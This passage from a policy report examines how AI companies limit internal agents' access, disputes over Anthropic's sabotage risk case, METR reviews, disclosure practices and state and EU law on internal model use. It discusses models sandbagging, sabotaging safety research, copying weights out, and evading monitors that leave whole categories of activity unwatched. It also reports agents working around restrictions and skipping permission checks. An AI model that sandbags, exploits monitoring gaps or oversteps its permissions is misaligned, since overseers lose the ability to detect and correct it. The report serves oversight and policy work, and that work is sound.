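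The overall risk is about six times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Incidents that make an error in the argument more likely therefore matter even if they don't match any harm on the company's list.

In its August report, Anthropic is much more confident that no model secretly pursues its own goals across most of its work than that its safeguards would stop such a model. The company considers severe, unknown misalignment of this kind "very unlikely", but says its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it did exist. thezvi disagrees even with that, because misalignment this widespread would already have escaped detection, so the company probably wouldn't have done anything about it.

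### What METR's reviews concluded

METR has reviewed several versions of this case. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report for its March 2026 review. METR (2026) disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, which METR thought might weaken the alignment assessment. This objection is serious because the alignment assessment is the main protection against diffuse sabotage.

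Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the August misalignment rating on October 20. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the review questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. These findings are compatible, since a conclusion can be right even if some of the argument for it is poor. But the reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to go on, so they could support the company's judgement more than they could confirm the facts behind it. For example, they couldn't have discovered a gap in monitoring that Anthropic had missed.

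Reviewers had much better access for a November review of a different part of the same report, on the risks of AI automating research. Anthropic gave them a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. That review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

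In February, Anthropic's case against diffuse sabotage depended partly on people taking part in all the critical research. As models get closer to doing that research themselves, human participation provides less protection, and the company's permissions don't replace that lost protection.

### Whether the limits are enough for now

Anthropic thinks the limits are enough for its current models, given its evidence about their goals. The best support for this view is that misbehaving models have so far been fairly conspicuous, as they were in the summer's incidents, and such obvious misbehavior is likely to be caught before long. METR's agreement that the risk is low is also some evidence, particularly in November, when its reviewers had seen a lot of non-public data.

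In August, Anthropic extended the argument to reversible harms other than sandbagging. It reasons that a model would probably have to try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors operate, and that the company would detect at least one and then prevent the rest. Each step is plausible, but the monitoring gaps that Anthropic disclosed in the same report weaken the second, since an agent that worked only where monitoring was sparse could try many times without being detected.

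thezvi attacks the third link. A company already sees plenty of minor misbehaviour, such as agents working around a restriction to finish a task, and tolerates much of it. An early attempt at something worse might look like more of the same. Under this objection, monitors could catch the attempt and the company could still fail to act, because nobody would recognise what they had caught.

thezvi also doubts that ruling out eight listed pathways tells a company much about the ones it hasn't thought of. Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, so they aren't a fair test of how it would cope with a surprise. The events at OpenAI in July are a good example, because the agents disrupted the company's research without any apparent aim of sabotaging safety work.

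Scale and skill are the other main reasons for doubt. A model is no longer comparable to a single insider when thousands of copies work at once. Small gains in skill can also greatly improve the odds of completing several difficult steps. In February, Anthropic wrote that a gain in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 pace would call into question whether its assessment applied to the new model. Two months later, it judged the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to be larger than those between previous releases.

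thezvi agrees with the overall rating of "low" and accepts that the models probably can't yet hide a serious plan. The two sides disagree mainly about how much warning there will be. If models become dangerous gradually, clumsy attempts will come first, and Anthropic's approach should catch some of them. If a model becomes good at hiding before it starts trying, there may be no clumsy attempts to catch. Present evidence doesn't settle which is more likely, and a scheming model would have reason to make the danger appear to be growing gradually.

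Waiting for a warning is a poor way to protect weights because a company can't undo a successful theft. In February, Anthropic suggested that the benefit of catching a model attempting theft arguably outweighed the potential damage if it succeeded. That may have been true of Opus 4.6, which would have had trouble paying for the computers it needed to run. thezvi rejects the idea for Model 2, and a company seems to have little reason to test it.

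### The cost of tight limits to safety research

If an agent can sabotage research with only the access the research requires, the one access limit sure to stop it is to keep agents off the work altogether. The February report contains enough figures for a rough idea of what that would cost. In a small staff survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 made people 100% more productive, which means that a four-week study would take eight weeks without it. Suppose a sandbagging agent would stretch the same study to 16 weeks, using Anthropic's fourfold figure as the worst case. If *p* is the chance that the agent is sandbagging, using it takes as long on average as doing without it when:

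4(1 − *p*) + 16*p* = 8, so *p* = 1/3

If only speed mattered, a safety team would do better to use the agent unless it thought the chance of sandbagging was more than one in three. The figures are uncertain because people are poor judges of their own productivity, and individual estimates in the survey ranged from 30% to 700%. The calculation also leaves out the worse possibility that the agent produces a false result and the company believes it. A team might reasonably use agents for most studies but not for the few that a release decision depends on.

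Less drastic limits can also make it harder to study a model's goals, because much of the evidence comes from work that needs generous access. Anthropic had researchers spend several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6's internal workings, and it altered those workings during tests to make the model less likely to think it was being tested. Neither can be done through a service that only returns answers. The company also gave its automated auditor internal documents and transcripts of high-stakes work by real agents to make its test scenarios more realistic. A strict rule against any model reading such material would have made a leak of sensitive information less likely, but it would also have made the tests easier to recognise.

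Safety tests have become more restricted. In October, Anthropic decided to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was sensible, but tests without the web can't show how agents behave with web access.

Staff may also find ways around controls that slow them down. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as the research cited by Michael and Roesner on people who grant too much access when they face too many prompts. The unchecked agents on Anthropic's sensitive cluster aren't a clear example, since outdated instructions caused the problem rather than an impatient employee.

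Some limits take much more time than others. In Omar's case, setting up task permissions might take an afternoon, and they block three of the seven harms outright. Most of them don't interfere with the agent's work, because it has no reason to read the weights or change the training data. Code review takes longer. If the agent makes 12 changes to the scoring code and waits three hours for each approval, the reviews add 36 hours to the project, mainly to make one harm easier to detect. Omar could cut the wait to six hours by sending the changes in two batches. If he doesn't, and the release decision is due on Friday, he may well ask for an exception, and the easiest one to grant is letting the agent use his own full credentials.

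## What companies disclose and what the law requires

If Omar's company lets the agent use his full credentials so that he can meet a Friday deadline, people outside the company will probably never hear about it. They learn about limits on agents' access mostly from documents that AI companies choose to publish, and some companies publish far more than others.

In the table, "detailed" means a company has stated a rule, step or number specific enough for an outsider to check. "General" means it has described a control only in outline. Each date is the date of the latest document used for the rating.

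| Company | Who gets unreleased models | Whose credentials agents use | How the company limits tools | Which code gets a review | What needs extra approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed, Nov 2026 | Detailed, Aug 2026 | Detailed, Oct 2026 | Detailed, 2026 | Detailed, Feb 2026 |
| OpenAI | Detailed, Nov 2026 | Nothing found | Detailed, Nov 2026 | Nothing found | General, Nov 2026 |
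| Google DeepMind | Nothing found | Nothing found | General, 2025 | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Meta | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Microsoft | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| xAI | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

A company marked "nothing found" may still have the control, and may even have described it publicly. Google DeepMind published an AI control roadmap in June 2026, and Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model in May, so their rows may leave out some public information. All four companies at the bottom have promised to protect model weights, but a company doesn't get a mark for that promise alone. Google's one mark is based on a 2025 document, cited by Charnock and colleagues, about software that allows an agent's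 action, blocks it or asks the user. The document describes agents in general and may not match what the company's own researchers use.

The table measures how much each company discloses, not how safe it is. Anthropic's row is full partly because the company has published long accounts of its own failures. A ranking by published failures would put Anthropic below a company that had disclosed nothing.

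### How far to trust company statements

Admissions are the most credible part of company disclosures, since a company has little reason to invent a gap in its own monitoring. Reassuring figures need more careful reading because the company decides what to count.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only its "most-used internal platform", and that OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in "most" deployment settings. Such limits can matter a great deal. Suppose a company's agents run for a million hours a week, 800,000 of them on its most-used platform, and it monitors 99.9% of that platform and nothing else:

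800,000 × 0.999 = 799,200 hours monitored, or about 80% of the total

The company could truthfully report 99.9% coverage of its main platform while a fifth of its agents' work went unwatched.

The activity that companies don't monitor may be the riskiest. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. At Anthropic, METR's tester found that monitoring had missed whole categories of agent activity. The tester could also reliably evade the monitors with simple attacks, although Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%.

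Redactions cause a different problem, because readers have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Pistillo and colleagues describe METR's November assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic as the most extensive independent one to date. But redactions hid most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much compute went to safety work was dropped partway through.

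Even honest, complete figures would be hard to compare. Anthropic reports how much of its research AI leads, using a six-level scale of automation. OpenAI uses the same list of research tasks but reports how often its agents succeed at them. Neither figure can substitute for the other, because an agent could succeed at nearly every task while a person made all the decisions, or fail often while working unsupervised. The reports companies issue with new models don't help much either, since they cover one model at its public release and include little about how the company organises its research.

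Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a full account of access criteria, monitoring and staff vetting could help a malicious insider. For the same reason, organisations rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. A misbehaving AI system might also read whatever a company publishes about its defences.

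These are strong reasons to withhold how a control works, but weaker reasons to withhold how much it covers. A company could disclose that 40 people can read its weights, or that 12% of its merged code had no human review, without telling a thief which account to attack. It could give the more sensitive details to a regulator in confidence.

### What the laws say about internal use

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses nearly the same wording. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, but the others must still show that they comply with the Act.

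| Law or code | What a large developer must report | Outside checks | Agents' permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A public framework covering catastrophic risk from internal use; confidential summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | None built into the law | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers must also register | None built into the law | Not required |
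| Illinois SB 315 | A public framework, including how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards | A yearly independent audit of compliance | No requirement found |
| EU Code of Practice | How the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models; all security measures; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Qualified external evaluators for tests of models | Not by name, though "all security mitigations" could include them |

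SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer's framework to cover the risk of a frontier model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, which comes close to naming the danger of a scheming model. They also require developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model "extensively internally". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours.

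But the company writes the framework, and Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for it. A framework that promised agents "appropriate" access would apparently be enough. Companies must then follow what they wrote, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. This gives cautious companies a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

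There is a reasonable case for starting with compulsory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that this is the right first step because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, gives a similar rationale for SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they say.

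Verification is much less developed. Kwon and Casper found nothing in either state's law that provides an independent way to verify company statements. Regulators receive summaries of risk assessments but not the data behind them, and California's law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Ziosi concludes that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents.

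The EU code addresses the threat from misaligned models most directly. One appendix requires signatories to guard against insider threats, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems or carrying out sabotage. The code also treats access to additional tools as a change that may require an updated report. It is less certain that any of this applies to a model used only inside the company. Developers must give the European AI Office a detailed report when they place a model on the market, but Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive only a high-level framework for purely internal models. They also describe an untested reading of the AI Act under which a model counts as placed on the market once a company builds it into a system for its own use. Under that reading, the detailed report might be required for internal models too.

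### The gaps found in January 2026

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how these rules treat internal use, and each affects permissions in particular.

One problem is that neither state defines "extensively", so a company can't tell whether the word refers to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. If only one team uses a new model, for three weeks, the company could argue that this use is extensive or that it isn't.

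Internal systems change constantly, but disclosure duties apply only at fixed times or when the company decides a change is important enough. An agent might gain permission to read experiment logs in January, start jobs in February and edit shared scoring code in March. Each change is small, but by the end of March the agent can run an experiment and change how it is scored. The company could judge each change too minor to report, and the quarterly summary might not list them. The EU code improves on this by tying updates to the changes themselves, but it too leaves the developer to judge whether a change has undermined its earlier safety argument.

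Regulators may not know to ask about an internal model because they may not know it exists. New York's register will identify the large developers but not the models they run. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, and Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, shows how hard it is to close all three gaps at once. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, which is far more than any state can demand. But its main sanction is a ban on releasing the model, which wouldn't deter a company that planned to use the model only internally.

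The Illinois audit adds an outside check that California and New York lack, but its value depends on how specific the company's promises are. If a company says in its framework that two people must approve every request to read model weights, an auditor can pick 50 requests and look for the approvals, but the auditor has little to check if the company promises only "strong access controls".

In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets up independent verification organisations. An analysis for the California Assembly calls them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond the minimum requirements. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors.

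### A common format for risk reports

Delaney and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a single reporting format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A company would argue that its internal models are safe by presenting evidence on the models' means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Permissions come under opportunity. The report would state whether agents can run commands or change code and at what level of privilege, how much of their code reaches production without human review, and whether they can increase their own access.

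A confidential annex on human insiders would list the criteria for each access tier, roughly how many employees and contractors are in each tier, and how many people can use model versions with reduced safeguards. It makes sense to keep the criteria private, but withholding the headcounts seems overly cautious.

Companies would report every three months, and within 14 days if new evidence undermined their previous argument. They would have to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. That last rule would be especially useful because outsiders can't now tell whether a company has no rule on agents' credentials, has one it considers secret, or has one it never thought to mention.

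An assessor using this format would depend on the company for every document they inspect, including a technical annex with the full methods of each test. But a company can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. It was only because jobs had disappeared that Anthropic learned agents were skipping permission checks on its sensitive cluster. The day before, the company could have reported in good faith that the checks applied. Delaney and colleagues accept that reports can't replace safeguards and are useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them.

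They also doubt that the argument for safety can rely on access limits for long. Models may eventually have enough skill and broad enough access to do harm. The argument would then rest mainly on their motives, which are harder to measure than skill or access.

### Assessors inside the company

An assessor with an employee's access could have discovered the problem on Anthropic's cluster by starting an agent there and seeing whether the checks applied. Charnock and colleagues want assessors with this access to work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessors would compare each company's written rules on permissions with what its agents can do. They would also test sandboxes in use, check whether an agent could obtain credentials, data or compute that its task doesn't require, and review how the company grants additional permissions.

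Companies may object that visiting assessors will learn trade secrets, a risk other industries already handle. European bank inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. Charnock and colleagues argue that an assessor under similar restrictions might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor within a month.

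The fear of embarrassing findings is harder to address, because assessments are meant to uncover problems. A court can also force a company to hand over written findings, as when a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. The heads of xAI and Microsoft have signalled general support for assessments, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to them.

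Charnock and colleagues mention that one way to reassure companies is an exit clause, which would let a company withdraw before the assessor publishes anything. Such a clause would weaken every favourable report, because readers couldn't know how many unfavourable ones went unpublished. It also fits badly with their own recommendation that assessors keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

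Cost is a further objection. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages between agents to examine, and the AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 of model time. They couldn't question the model involved, and an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Assessing permissions before an incident should be cheaper than reconstructing afterwards what thousands of agents did. But few organisations can do this work, and a team that spends months inside one company has less time for the others.

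### Apollo's measures of delegated review and authority

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to provide figures on how much reviewing and deciding they have handed over to agents. They also want a task force at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US body, to turn their proposed measures into a common standard. The measures include tests with planted flaws, a list of decisions reserved for people, and the time between a harmful act and its remedy. That time is the sum of three delays: until a monitor flags the act, until a person looks at the flag, and until someone deals with the problem. In the case that OpenAI disclosed in September, the three delays totaled 168 minutes. Reporting only the monitor's delay would have left out about 90% of that time.

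Another measure would show how autonomously agents work on each type of task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every step. A company-wide average can hide such lines. Suppose a company has 20 lines of research with five tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those 26 could be spread across all 20 lines, with people involved in each one. Or they could include every task in five of the lines, which would then run with little human direction. The average is 26% in both cases, but a misaligned model would have much more freedom in the second.

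An assessor would need records of flags and the responses to them, the results of the planted-flaw tests, and logs of how much compute agents used without asking anyone. Pistillo and colleagues want independent parties to examine these figures, partly because a company could improve some of them without becoming safer. For instance, it could cut its response time by letting agents close flags themselves, so Pistillo and colleagues would count those flags separately.

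They concede that no single measure gives a complete picture. Their list also covers little about which employees may use a new model or whose credentials an agent uses, so it would leave two of the table's five columns mostly empty. Apollo is already one of OpenAI's embedded assessors and could gain work from a rule that required more outside assessment. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to set the standard, but it doesn't make the measures wrong.

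The proposals address different weaknesses and would be stronger together. If a company stated in the common format that no agent can read model weights without a second person's approval, an embedded assessor could test that claim. Apollo's measures would then show whether the approvers ever rejected a bad request.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

California may soon require some of this. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations for strengthening the state's AI safety laws, which its Government Operations Agency published in November 2026. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving each one to write its own. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training and development as well as at deployment. They would need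 verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

Baseline standards would address the biggest weakness of SB 53, and testing during development would cover models that a company never releases. But the governor's summary doesn't mention agents' permissions, credentials or access tiers, so their inclusion would depend on how the state writes the standards. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency also recommended compulsory reporting of automation levels, similar to what Anthropic now publishes voluntarily. The power to order a shutdown also depends on disclosure, because the state must first know that the model exists.

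None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In December, Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reported on the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. If the bill passes, the largest developers will have to let assessors in.
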